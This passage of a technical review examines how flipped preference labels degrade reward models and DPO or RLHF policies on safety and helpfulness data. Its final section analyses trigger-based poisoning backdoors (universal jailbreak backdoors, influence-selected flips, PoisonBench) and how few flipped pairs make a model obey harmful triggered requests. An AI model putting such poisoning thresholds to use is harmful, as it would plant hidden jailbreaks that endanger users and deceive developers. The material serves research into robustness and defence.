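Shen and colleagues also measured accuracy on held-out pairs from each training dataset. This is a more direct test, because the flipped labels and the test pairs come from the same source. Besides HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, they used LMSYS, a collection of votes from a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. The table gives the share of its best accuracy that each reward model kept with 30% of the labels flipped:

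| Starting model | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 92.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 94.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 84.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 90.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

These models are old, but the table is still the best support for the view that safety labels are more fragile under random flips. With three of the four starting models, accuracy fell more on both datasets that contain harm pairs than on either dataset that doesn't. The exception is Llama 2 Chat. Its developers had already trained it on part of HH-RLHF, which may have protected its accuracy on that dataset.

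The share of accuracy a model keeps depends partly on where it started, because guessing is right half the time. A model that starts at 65% and loses everything it learned still keeps 77% of its accuracy, while one that starts at 90% keeps only 56%. Accuracy on HH-RLHF starts low. Even when trained on clean labels, Wu's 86-million-parameter model agreed with only about 67% of the test labels. If the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model started near that level, keeping 78.9% would leave it at about 53%, barely better than guessing. The damage on HH-RLHF is therefore probably worse than the table suggests.

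The same adjustment changes the result on RM-Bench. With half the labels replaced in Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment, Safety lost more points than Chat, but it kept 87% of its lead over guessing while Chat kept 79%. Chat started at 66.9%, so it had fewer points to lose. A developer who wants to know how many more errors to expect can use the drop in points. The share of the lead kept is a better measure of how much of the learned preference survives, but it becomes unstable when the starting lead is small.

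Flips reduce the effective amount of data, which may explain most of the accuracy loss on PKU-SafeRLHF. By the classical formula, a dataset with 30% of its labels flipped is equivalent to a clean one about 1/6.25 the size, which is like halving the dataset 2.6 times. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on PKU-SafeRLHF rose by 2.4% to 4.7% with each doubling of the data, more than on the other datasets. Halving it 2.6 times should then lower accuracy by roughly 6% to 12%, and the actual losses were between 6% and 15%. Its pairs are less redundant, so reward models needed at least half of them to reach 95% of full accuracy. LMSYS is about the same size, but reward models trained on it lost less accuracy from flips, which suggests that redundancy matters more than the number of pairs.

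HH-RLHF needs a different explanation. Some models reached 95% of their full accuracy with as little as 10% to 25% of its pairs, so the loss of effective data should have lowered accuracy by only around 5%, but accuracy fell by between 7% and 21%. Shen and colleagues point to two other properties of the dataset. The two answers in each pair tend to be much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, and the labels may have contained more errors to begin with. Both properties come from how Bai and colleagues collected the data, and neither is specific to harm, so HH-RLHF's helpfulness pairs alone might show the same weakness.

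Shen and colleagues also don't say whether they trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's safety labels or its helpfulness labels. If they used the helpfulness labels, the PKU-SafeRLHF column shows the effect of flipping helpfulness labels on risky prompts, and most of the apparent evidence that safety labels are fragile disappears.

Helpfulness data also contains both clear and unclear labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two examples unrelated to harm. In one, the user asks to move an appointment to 10 a.m. and an answer changes it to 2 p.m., so annotators should easily agree that it's worse. In the other, one answer offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and reasonable people could prefer either. Random flips might therefore do less damage in a helpfulness dataset of precise instructions than in a safety dataset of similar refusals.

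This somewhat supports the view that the properties of the pairs matter more than their subject. These experiments don't test selection, because random flips fall on influential and unimportant pairs alike. They also don't test the main form of the scarcity argument, in which all the flips fall on a small set of harm pairs.

### Confidence falls before accuracy

Flips can shrink margins well before they change accuracy. For example, an ideal reward model trained on clean labels gives a margin of 4.6 to a pair on which 99% of careful annotators would agree, and 0.41 to a pair on which 60% would. With 20% of labels flipped, the margins shrink to 1.35 and 0.24. The average margin falls by more than two-thirds, but accuracy stays at 100% because the model still ranks both pairs correctly.

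Wu measured both quantities on HH-RLHF, with random flips at rates up to 50%. For the 86-million-parameter DeBERTa model, the results were:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Wu estimates that the average margin halved at 16.3% flips for this model and at 32.6% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Most of the margin can therefore disappear before accuracy drops much. The share of test pairs that DeBERTa ranked correctly with high confidence dropped from 39% to almost none at 50% flips. Confident mistakes didn't become more common, so the model had become unsure about everything and hadn't learned the reverse preferences.

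At 10% flips, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, but it chose a different answer from the clean model on 11.3% of test pairs. It must therefore have gone from right to wrong on about 6.1% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5.2%. Some of these changes may be variation between training runs. Wu could detect 10% flips statistically by training five models on the flipped data and comparing them with clean ones, but developers don't normally have a known-clean model for comparison.

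The theory puts a limit on how late the margin should halve. The ideal margin is $\ln\frac{p_\varepsilon}{1-p_\varepsilon}$, where $p_\varepsilon$ is the share of labels that still favour the better answer after random flips. It reaches half its clean value at these flip rates:

| Annotators who would agree | Clean margin | Flips that halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 8% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 19% |
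| 60% | 0.41 | 25% |

The rate never exceeds 25%, however close the pair. DeBERTa's 16.3% is within this limit, but Gemma's 32.6% is above it. Wu trained for only one pass over the data, so Gemma's margins may not have reached their ideal values. Wu also did no runs between 30% and 50% flips, so Gemma's figure depends on the curve fitted to results at other flip rates. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more flips, which is plausible, but two models of different designs aren't enough to establish a trend.

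Shen and colleagues found that reward models lost confidence in all four datasets as flips increased, with the probability given to the better answer moving toward 50%. The shift was faster for HH-RLHF and LMSYS than for the other two, even though LMSYS was among the datasets where accuracy held up best. Checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. For one model trained on UltraFeedback, the average mismatch fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flips, so the corrupted model looked better by this measure.

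An error measure that takes confidence into account can make safety data look either sturdier or more fragile. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* compares three datasets with 20% of the labels flipped. The labels apply to single answers, which are either above or below a threshold for helpfulness in HelpSteer (the forerunner of HelpSteer2), overall quality in UltraFeedback, and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. A small network predicts the label from the internal state of an existing reward model. The table shows how an uncorrected network did on clean test labels, along with SelectiveRM, a training method that drops labels which conflict with those on similar answers:

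| Dataset | Uncorrected, 20% flips: squared error | Uncorrected, 20% flips: $R^2$ | SelectiveRM, 20% flips: $R^2$ | SelectiveRM, 5% flips: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.087 | 0.308 | 0.376 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.395 | 0.461 | 0.474 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.642 | 0.772 | 0.791 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The uncorrected network did far better on the safety data than on either of the other datasets. But there is no uncorrected run on clean labels, so harm may have been easier to predict even without flipped labels.

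HelpSteer's very low score probably has more to do with uneven classes than with helpfulness. Dividing the squared error by $1-R^2$ gives the variance of the test labels, which is about 0.09 for HelpSteer and 0.25 for PKU-SafeRLHF. For labels with two values, these variances mean that the rarer class makes up about a tenth of HelpSteer's labels and about half of PKU-SafeRLHF's. If the training labels have the same 10–90 split, then after 20% of each class is flipped, 26% of all labels name the rarer class, 8% correctly and 18% falsely. Most of the labels for that class are then wrong, which wouldn't happen in a balanced dataset at the same flip rate. Labels that compare two answers don't have this problem, because the order of the answers in a pair is arbitrary.

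SelectiveRM was tested at two flip rates, which allows a fairer comparison. When the flip rate rose from 5% to 20%, it lost about 2% of its $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF, 3% on UltraFeedback and 18% on HelpSteer. The extra flips therefore did about as much damage on safety data as on UltraFeedback's general-quality data. However, SelectiveRM is designed to remove wrong labels, which may hide differences that would appear in ordinary training.

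Measured by squared error, by contrast, flips seem to do more damage to safety. The uncorrected network's error at 20% flips was 0.037 higher than SelectiveRM's at 5% flips on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only 0.016 higher on UltraFeedback. That difference could arise simply because annotators agree more on safety labels. If every annotator would give an answer the same label, an ideal model trained with 20% flips predicts that label with 80% probability, which adds 0.04 to the squared error but leaves the answer in the right class. If only 60% of annotators would give it that label, the prediction falls from 60% to 56% and the error rises by just 0.0016.

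The first two views can therefore both be partly right about random flips. If harm pairs are clearer than helpfulness pairs, safety accuracy should stay high for longer, while safety margins should shrink sooner. Scaling up all the scores could restore the old margins, but it wouldn't repair the model, because it would enlarge the errors by the same factor. The lost signal matters when the scores are used to choose between answers. In Wu's test of picking the best of several answers, a reward model trained with 50% flips did no better than picking at random.

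## How much of the damage reaches the trained model

A small loss in a reward model's scores can change the policy's answers a lot or hardly at all, depending on how strongly training optimizes for high scores and how close it keeps the policy to the starting model.

### How training magnifies errors or absorbs them

If flipped labels raise one answer's score by $\delta$ relative to another's, the ideal RLHF policy's odds between the two answers change by a factor of

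$$e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

An error of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the wrong answer over the right one by about 2.7 when $\beta=0.5$ and by about 148 when $\beta=0.1$.

Reward model errors also have a larger effect when a system samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a risky prompt 1% of the time, and the reward model mistakenly scores such answers above all others. A system that samples 64 answers will then return a harmful one about 47% of the time, because $1-0.99^{64}\approx0.47$.

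The divergence penalty works in the other direction. If training moves the rate of harmful answers from $p_0$ to $p$, the policy's divergence from the starting model must be at least

$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}.$$

Suppose the penalty keeps the divergence at or below 0.02. A rate of 50% then can't move by more than about 10 points. A rate of 1% can't rise above about 3.6%, which is a smaller change in points but still more than triples the rate. A divergence of 0.02 is a tight limit, since picking the best of 64 answers can produce one of up to about 3.2.

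The penalty for moving away from the starting model only helps if that model behaves well. It protects existing refusals of dangerous requests from flipped labels, but if the model usually complies with such requests, the penalty limits the effect of the correct labels that would teach it to refuse.

### Slow losses, then fast ones

The most quoted measurement of how random flips affect a policy comes from Gao and colleagues (2024). They used DPO with $\beta=0.5$ to train T5-Large, which is small by current standards at 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and reply in dialogues from HH-RLHF. An 11-billion-parameter reward model labelled pairs of the policy's own answers. They corrupted up to half of these labels and used the same reward model to judge the results, so the uncorrupted labels agreed perfectly with the judge. They repeated each run five to ten times.

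Below 30% noise, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, where the win rate stayed above 50%, but made the model worse when the labels were completely random.

The abstract reports only the steepest part of this curve, where 10 more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. Liang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues, among others, have repeated the figure as a 30% lower win rate for 10% more noise, without mentioning that noise must already be very high. Applying the figure to the first 10% of flips overstates the measured loss at least threefold.

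The ideal DPO policy loses ground in a similar pattern. Take a clear pair whose two answers the starting model considers equally likely. With $\beta=0.5$ and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels flipped, the ideal policy chooses the better answer with probability

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\varepsilon^2}.$$

| Random flips | Better answer chosen | Points lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|
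| 0% | 100% | |
| 10% | 98.8% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 94.1% | 4.7 |
| 30% | 84.5% | 9.6 |
| 40% | 69.2% | 15.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 19.2 |

This probability shows why early flips can do little visible damage, though it isn't a win rate. When the odds favour the better answer by 81 to 1, they can fall a lot before the policy often picks the worse one.

Gao and colleagues also tried raising $\beta$ to strengthen the penalty, but this generally failed to reduce the damage and sometimes made the policy worse. The penalty limits what the policy learns from correct labels as well as flipped ones, so it can't remove only the effect of the flips. They also found that, at the same overall rate, noise concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as noise spread evenly, whereas Wu found that flips on close pairs did far more damage to a reward model.

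This experiment may not test only helpfulness. Gao and colleagues describe their dialogue data as the helpful part of HH-RLHF, but the 161,000 training examples they report match the size of the whole dataset, which includes harm pairs.

### Flipped helpfulness labels

Luo and colleagues provide much more recent figures, from October 2026. They used DPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. A separate reward model compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained the same way on the original labels. A win rate of 50% therefore means that the flips did no damage. The figures are averages over three runs:

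| Labels flipped | Win rate of ordinary DPO | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 10% | 45.9% | 4.1 |
| 20% | 41.7% | 8.3 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 15.5 |

The policy seems to lose more than a reward model's accuracy would suggest. Wu's smaller reward model lost only 4.5 points of accuracy at 30% flips. Training may have magnified the damage, but win rate and accuracy measure different things. A win rate can fall because the policy learned the right preference too weakly, which accuracy doesn't measure. The policy's steady decline looks more like the loss of margin that Wu measured than the loss of accuracy.

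The ideal-policy formula doesn't explain this decline. At $\beta=0.01$, the value Luo and colleagues used, the ideal policy would favour the better answer in a clear pair by a 37-digit factor, even with 30% of the labels flipped. Real training stops far short of that. Flips weaken the initial push toward the better answer, so the policy probably moves less far toward it in the same number of steps. It may also memorise some of the wrong labels.

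The flipped data still contained enough information to train a better policy. Luo and colleagues' method, which reduces the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts, reached a win rate of 55.1% with 30% of labels flipped. It reached 52.8% without added flips, so part of its advantage is unrelated to them.

Cho, Kim and Kim (*Learning Where It Matters*, 2026) also measured a large loss on UltraFeedback. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. The starting model had a win rate of 17.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a public test that compares answers with those of a fixed model and adjusts for length. Training on the original labels raised the win rate to 32.1%, and three further runs averaged 31.4%. With 20% of the labels flipped, the win rate reached only 25.1%.

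The flips therefore removed 6 or 7 points, a little under half of the gain from training. The drop might be larger or smaller with ordinary DPO, because SimPO has no reference model to constrain the policy.

### Flipped safety labels

For safety, the closest counterpart is the label-flip test that Yang and colleagues ran alongside their study of sensitive neurons. They flipped up to 40% of the labels in a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF and tested the trained policies against clean data. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers for safety. Yang and colleagues describe ordinary DPO's decline as pronounced but show the win rates at each flip rate only in a graph.

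DPO variants designed for noisy labels lost less at first but also deteriorated when many labels were wrong. The method that held up best used a second reward model to guide the policy. That model had been trained on PKU-SafeRLHF before the labels were flipped, so it gave the policy information that the flips had removed.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF with flipped labels, using CompassDPO, a method first posted as wDPO. It limits the influence of the pairs with the highest losses and weakens updates that conflict with the preference the model is already learning. Across four starting models, CompassDPO was more robust than ordinary DPO, especially when extra labels were flipped. Ordinary DPO therefore loses some safety that a different training loss can preserve, but this comparison can't show whether safety or helpfulness suffers more.

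The table sets the ordinary DPO results side by side:

| | Helpfulness (Luo and colleagues) | Safety (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 19,852 from UltraFeedback | 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF |
| Models in the flip test | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-3B |
| $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Answers compared with | Those of a policy trained on the original labels | The preferred answers in the dataset |
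| Win rate, no flips | 50.0% | 44.2% for Pythia, 73.7% for Llama |
| Win rate, 10% flips | 45.9% | Graph only |
| Win rate, 20% flips | 41.7% | Graph only |
| Win rate, 30% flips | 34.5% | No published figure |
| Win rate, 40% flips | Not tested | Graph only |

The comparison would be weak even with exact values for every cell, because the penalty parameters differ by a factor of ten and each win rate is measured against a different opponent. A 50% win rate means that nothing was lost if the opponent is a policy trained on clean labels, but if the opponent is the dataset's preferred answers, it means that the policy is about as safe as those answers, which could be a large improvement or a large decline.

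The effect of flipped labels also depends on the starting model. One automated judge classed 66.8% of Llama-3.2-3B's answers as unsafe before DPO and 11.3% after DPO on the original labels, so flipped labels in this experiment mainly make the improvement smaller. Their effect could differ in a model that was already safe, where the penalty would help to preserve refusals. Any loss has to be measured against the run without flips, because likelihood displacement can weaken refusals even when the labels are correct.

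### From a corrupted reward model to the policy

DPO has no separate reward model, so it can't be used to study how errors pass from a reward model to a policy. Wu used reward models trained on HH-RLHF with different shares of the labels flipped at random. For each of 200 prompts, each reward model picked the best of up to 64 answers from another model, Gemma-3n-E4B. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the chosen answers.

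Picking from more answers improved the clean model's scores less as flips increased, and not at all at 50% flips. But every corrupted reward model, including the one trained with 50% flips, gave its own choices higher scores as the number of answers grew, so a developer who tracked only those scores would have seen steady progress.

The rise is guaranteed by the way the system chooses. Even if the reward model assigned random numbers, the highest of 64 would usually be larger than the highest of four. Suppose the corrupted and clean scores both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of $\rho$. If $a_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, then in units of standard deviation,

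$$\text{reported gain}=a_N,\qquad \text{true gain}=\rho\,a_N.$$

For 64 answers, $a_N$ is about 2.3. The true gain is about 1.9 when the correlation is 0.8 and zero when the correlation is zero, while the reported gain stays at 2.3. At least under these assumptions, ranking errors reduce the true gain in proportion to how much they lower the correlation.

Smaller margins alone would do no damage here, because halving every score leaves the same answer ranked first. They would matter in RLHF, where halving every score has the same effect on the ideal policy as doubling $\beta$. The policy would stay closer to the starting model, which could help or hurt.

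Wu's test uses the clean reward model as a proxy for true quality, although that model's labels contain errors too. The results also don't separate prompts about harm from ordinary ones.

In October 2026, Pan and colleagues published a study of how corrupted labels affect models trained with full reinforcement learning, but only for safety. They trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF after deliberately corrupting some labels at rates that varied from answer to answer. These labels judge single answers as acceptable or not, so a wrong label isn't quite the same as a flipped pair. They then trained two policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

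The table compares a reward model trained directly on the corrupted labels with two that used a correction. SelectiveRM drops suspicious labels, and CleanRM estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, with the help of a small set of correct ones. The last three columns are safety scores from public tests, where higher is better:

| Policy | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
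| Qwen3-8B | Uncorrected | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
| Qwen3-8B | SelectiveRM | 0.727 | 0.432 | 0.661 |
| Qwen3-8B | CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncorrected | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SelectiveRM | 0.648 | 0.544 | 0.531 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

The gaps between the uncorrected and CleanRM rows range from 11 to 23 points. Pan and colleagues tested six reward models, and those that predicted the clean labels better also produced safer policies. The six ranked in the same order for both policies on all three tests. Reinforcement learning didn't cancel out the effect of the errors in this experiment.

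How much it magnified them is harder to judge. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the uncorrected reward model accounted for 65% of the variation in the clean labels and CleanRM for 80%. That 15-point gap is about as large as the gaps in policy safety, but the units are different. No policy was trained with a reward model that had seen only the original labels, so the total damage is unknown. Without matching runs on helpfulness labels, these results don't show whether safety is more fragile than helpfulness.

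### Why two points can mean a tripling or almost nothing

Suppose flipped safety labels raise the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 3%, and the same number of flipped helpfulness labels lowers a win rate from 50% to 48%. Both changes are 2 points. The first is a tripling, while the second looks like nothing. The choice of measure decides which kind of flip did more damage:

| Measure | Harmful answers, 1% to 3% | Win rate, 50% to 48% | Larger damage |
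|---|---|---|---|
| Change in points | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| Relative rise in bad outcomes | 200% | 4% | Safety |
| Relative fall in good outcomes | 2% | 4% | Helpfulness |
| Factor by which the odds of a bad outcome rise | 3.06 | 1.08 | Safety |

Researchers often report results as in the third row. For example, Pan and colleagues give CleanRM's improvement as a percentage of the uncorrected safety score. For Qwen3-8B, this makes the gain look four times as large on FFT (79%) as on HarmBench (19%). If the scores are shares of safe answers, unsafe answers fell by 32% on FFT and 39% on HarmBench, so by that measure the improvement was slightly larger on HarmBench.

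Win rates can also hide large relative changes in harm. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on the original labels with several methods. Two of the resulting policies had safety win rates of 82.5% and 87.5%, but one judge classed 4.39% of the first policy's answers as unsafe and 1.13% of the second's. If flips caused a similar change, the safety win rate would fall by only 5 points while the share of unsafe answers rose to about four times its original level.

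Relative changes are unreliable when the counts are small. The published percentages fit a test set of 798 prompts, which would make those rates 35 and 9 unsafe answers. A second judge's ratings also showed a fourfold difference, from 0.50% to 0.13%, but that is four unsafe answers versus one, so a single borderline judgement could halve the ratio.

A small rise in the rate of harmful answers can still be good evidence of a real change in safety, because rare outcomes vary less by chance. With 798 prompts in each test, a rise from 1% to 3% is almost three times its standard error. A drop in win rate from 50% to 48% is less than twice its standard error, even with 2,000 prompts.

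Percentage points are the right measure for counting extra bad answers, but odds are better for judging how strongly flips affect training, because a given error in the scores multiplies the ideal policy's odds by the same factor whatever their starting value. An error that raises the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 3% would raise the rate of an outcome that starts at 50% to about 75%.

Luo and colleagues' results give a rough standard for a future safety experiment. With 30% of the labels flipped, the odds that the policy would lose to one trained on the original labels rose by a factor of 1.9. If DPO on correct safety labels leaves 11.3% of answers unsafe, as in Yang and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B, multiplying the odds of an unsafe answer by 1.9 would raise that rate to about 19.4%. A much higher rate in an otherwise matched experiment would suggest that safety is more fragile than helpfulness,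 and a much lower rate would suggest the opposite. Small differences from 19.4% would mean little, because the factor comes from comparing two policies, while the rate of unsafe answers is measured on one.

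## How few flips are enough when they share a trigger

The claim that flipping 0.5% of preference labels can make a chat model harmful comes from experiments where the flipped pairs share a trigger. Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip a quarter of their harm pairs, selected deliberately, to do as much damage as flipping a random half.

### Why a trigger lowers the threshold

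Suppose somebody flips 212 labels in a dataset of 42,537 harm pairs, an overall flip rate of 0.5%. The trigger changes which prompts the wrong labels apply to:

| 212 flips among 42,537 pairs | Wrong labels on ordinary prompts | Wrong labels on triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a trigger | 0.5% | No such prompts |
| With a trigger | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 199 to 1, and the ideal margin from the earlier formula is $\ln(0.995/0.005)\approx5.3$ in favour of the safer answer. In the second row, every pair with the trigger in its prompt has a flipped label. At this local flip rate of 100%, the formula has no finite solution, because the loss on those pairs keeps falling as the margin becomes more negative. The overall flip rate doesn't enter the calculation, so the ideal result is the same for 20 triggered flips as for 2,000.

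Real training falls short of that ideal because the model has to identify the trigger from a limited number of examples, and the reversed preference has to carry over to prompts it hasn't seen. The experiments measure how many flips this takes.

Their thresholds are therefore a poor guide to ordinary annotation errors. A careless annotator doesn't add the same string to every prompt they mislabel, so correct labels on similar prompts counteract the mistakes. Errors that follow a recognisable feature are the exception. If an annotation team misreads a guideline and mislabels every question about medicines, the subject could act as a trigger.

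Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, found that a subject can act as a trigger, although they gave models wrong answers to imitate rather than flipping preference labels. In one of their three tasks, they trained small Qwen and Gemma models to refuse harmless requests about preventing self-harm or overdoses, which made the models less helpful on a safety subject. With 2% to 10% of the examples poisoned, depending on the task, the models showed the intended behaviour on 82% to 100% of new triggered prompts.

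A shared trigger also means that having few harm pairs is no reason to expect safety to fail before helpfulness. The flip rate on triggered prompts is 100% for both harm and helpfulness pairs.

### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, ran the first of these experiments, on the harm pairs of HH-RLHF. They added a trigger to some of the prompts, flipped the labels on those pairs, and trained reward models based on Llama 2. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in percent on about 2,200 test pairs. The last three columns show accuracy with the trigger present, after flips on random pairs, on the pairs with the most clearly harmful answers, or on pairs about a single topic:

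| Harm pairs flipped | Ordinary prompts | Trigger, random pairs | Trigger, most harmful pairs | Trigger, one topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | | |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 49.1 | 54.4 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 28.1 | 29.2 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 26.9 | |

The accuracy figures for ordinary prompts come from the models trained with random flips. None is below the clean model's accuracy, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would find nothing wrong.

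The clean model ranked 73.3% of the triggered pairs correctly, so a model that reversed all its choices would score 26.7%. Accuracy fell about two-thirds of the way to that score at 0.5% flips and almost all the way at 5%. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell similarly, from 76.3% to 45.1% at 0.5% flips and to 28.7% at 5%.

Flipping the most harmful pairs did not consistently do more damage than flipping random pairs. It did less at 0.5%, more at 3%, and about the same from 5% upward. The choice of test pairs can't explain gaps as large as those at 0.5% and 3%, but variation between training runs could.

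Changing the policy took about ten times as many flips. Rando and Tramèr trained policies with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and used a clean reward model to score the policies' answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. The policies stayed safe with 4% of the pairs flipped. At 5%, or about 2,130 pairs, the trigger began to produce harmful answers in both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, and the effect was stronger at 10%. Answers to prompts without the trigger remained about as safe as before.

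Part of the gap arises because, in reinforcement learning, the policy has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before a corrupted reward can reinforce it. The attacker chooses some prompts and labels but not the policy's answers. More flips help the attacker because the reward model then favors harmful answers by a wider margin and the policy trains on more triggered prompts. The second effect depends on the developer reusing the reward model's prompts to train the policy, as Rando and Tramèr assumed. They also assumed that nobody checked the labels.

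An attacker who targeted a single topic needed fewer flips. When all the flipped pairs concerned murder, 3% was enough to make the policy harmful on that topic, but the effect carried over poorly to other topics.

Later papers often don't distinguish between the two stages. *GREAT* (2025), for example, groups attacks on reward models with attacks on the finished policy and describes its predecessors as succeeding with 1–5% of the data. For Rando and Tramèr's attack with random flips, 5% is the figure that matters to users, since the 0.5% figure applies only to the reward model.

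### Fewer flips with DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues repeated the attack on the same harm pairs with DPO. When they chose pairs at random to flip and add the trigger to, they again needed 4% to 5% of the pairs. When they chose pairs by expected influence on training, they needed far fewer.

The table shows GPT-4's average ratings of Llama 2 7B's answers to triggered prompts. A rating of 1 means that the model declined and 5 means that it fully carried out a harmful request. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

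| Harm pairs flipped | Random, 2 epochs | Chosen, 2 epochs | Random, 5 epochs | Chosen, 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five epochs, flipping a selected 0.5% of the labels did as much damage as flipping a random 4%. The same 212 flips had almost no effect after two epochs. The 0.5% threshold therefore depends on repeated training as well as on which pairs are flipped, and a developer who trains for only one or two epochs may be less exposed.

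The threshold also varies between models. Pathmanathan and colleagues used a clean reward model to measure how much more harmful answers became when the trigger was present. After five epochs, 0.5% chosen flips raised this measure by 1.6 for Mistral 7B and 2.5 for Gemma 7B, about half as much as 4% random flips did (3.0 and 5.3). At 1%, chosen flips roughly matched or exceeded 4% random flips in all three models, so a threshold of 1% is better supported than 0.5%.

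With 4% or 5% of the pairs flipped, a smaller penalty parameter $\beta$ also made the Llama model more vulnerable, as expected.

It is unclear why choosing the pairs helped so much here and so little in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages protects RLHF against this kind of selection. But choosing pairs also gave little advantage in corrupting the reward model, which is trained in the first stage. The two groups also ranked pairs with different models, and the most influential pairs vary from one model to another.

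### The helpfulness counterpart

The closest equivalent for helpfulness is *PoisonBench*, a benchmark by Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025). They altered 3,098 pairs, or 5% of their UltraFeedback training set, so that the labels favoured answers that were worse in one respect when a trigger was present. They attacked helpfulness, instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty separately, and trained 22 models for one epoch with DPO. An open reward model then scored the answers on the quality under attack. Models trained on clean data mostly scored between 40 and 75.

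| Quality attacked | Average fall, 22 models | Smallest and largest fall | Llama-3.1-8B, clean | Llama-3.1-8B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.8 | 21.2 to 57.7 | 64.1 | 6.4 |
| Instruction-following | 36.9 | 15.3 to 47.5 | 68.0 | 30.9 |
| Truthfulness | 11.9 | 1.9 to 20.1 | 72.3 | 60.4 |
| Honesty | 5.3 | 0.2 to 11.6 | 71.7 | 63.6 |

The same number of altered pairs did eight times as much damage to helpfulness as to honesty, although neither attack concerned harm. On UltraFeedback's five-point scale, the two answers in each altered honesty pair differed by an average of 2.3 points on honesty, while those in each helpfulness pair differed by 1.9 points on helpfulness, so a weaker contrast in the honesty pairs can't explain the gap in damage.

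Length may explain part of the fall in helpfulness. In the helpfulness pairs, the better answers averaged 230 words and the worse ones 163, so the flipped labels also favoured shorter answers. But in the instruction-following pairs, the two answers were almost equally long, and the attack on those pairs still did nearly as much damage.

Larger models weren't more resistant to the attack. In the Qwen-2.5 family, it lowered helpfulness by 35.7 points in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 53.1 points in the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model started with a higher score, and both models lost around 80% of their starting scores.

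Fu and colleagues also attacked helpfulness and harmlessness side by side on HH-RLHF, using Llama-2-7B. This comes closer to a direct comparison than any of the experiments without triggers. With DPO, helpfulness fell by 37.2 points and harmlessness by 22.7. With each of four other preference-training methods, helpfulness fell by 11 to 18 points more than harmlessness.

These results are modest evidence against the view that safety is more fragile than helpfulness. Different parts of the reward model score helpfulness and harmlessness, so a point on one scale needn't equal a point on the other. Fu and colleagues give a 5% rate for their UltraFeedback attacks but no separate rate for this comparison, so the number of altered pairs may have differed. The helpfulness attack also affected prompts without the trigger. With DPO, the helpfulness score on those prompts changed by about 12 points,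 compared with less than 1 for harmlessness. If that change was a fall, the trigger itself did nearly equal damage, about 25 points to helpfulness and 22 to harmlessness.

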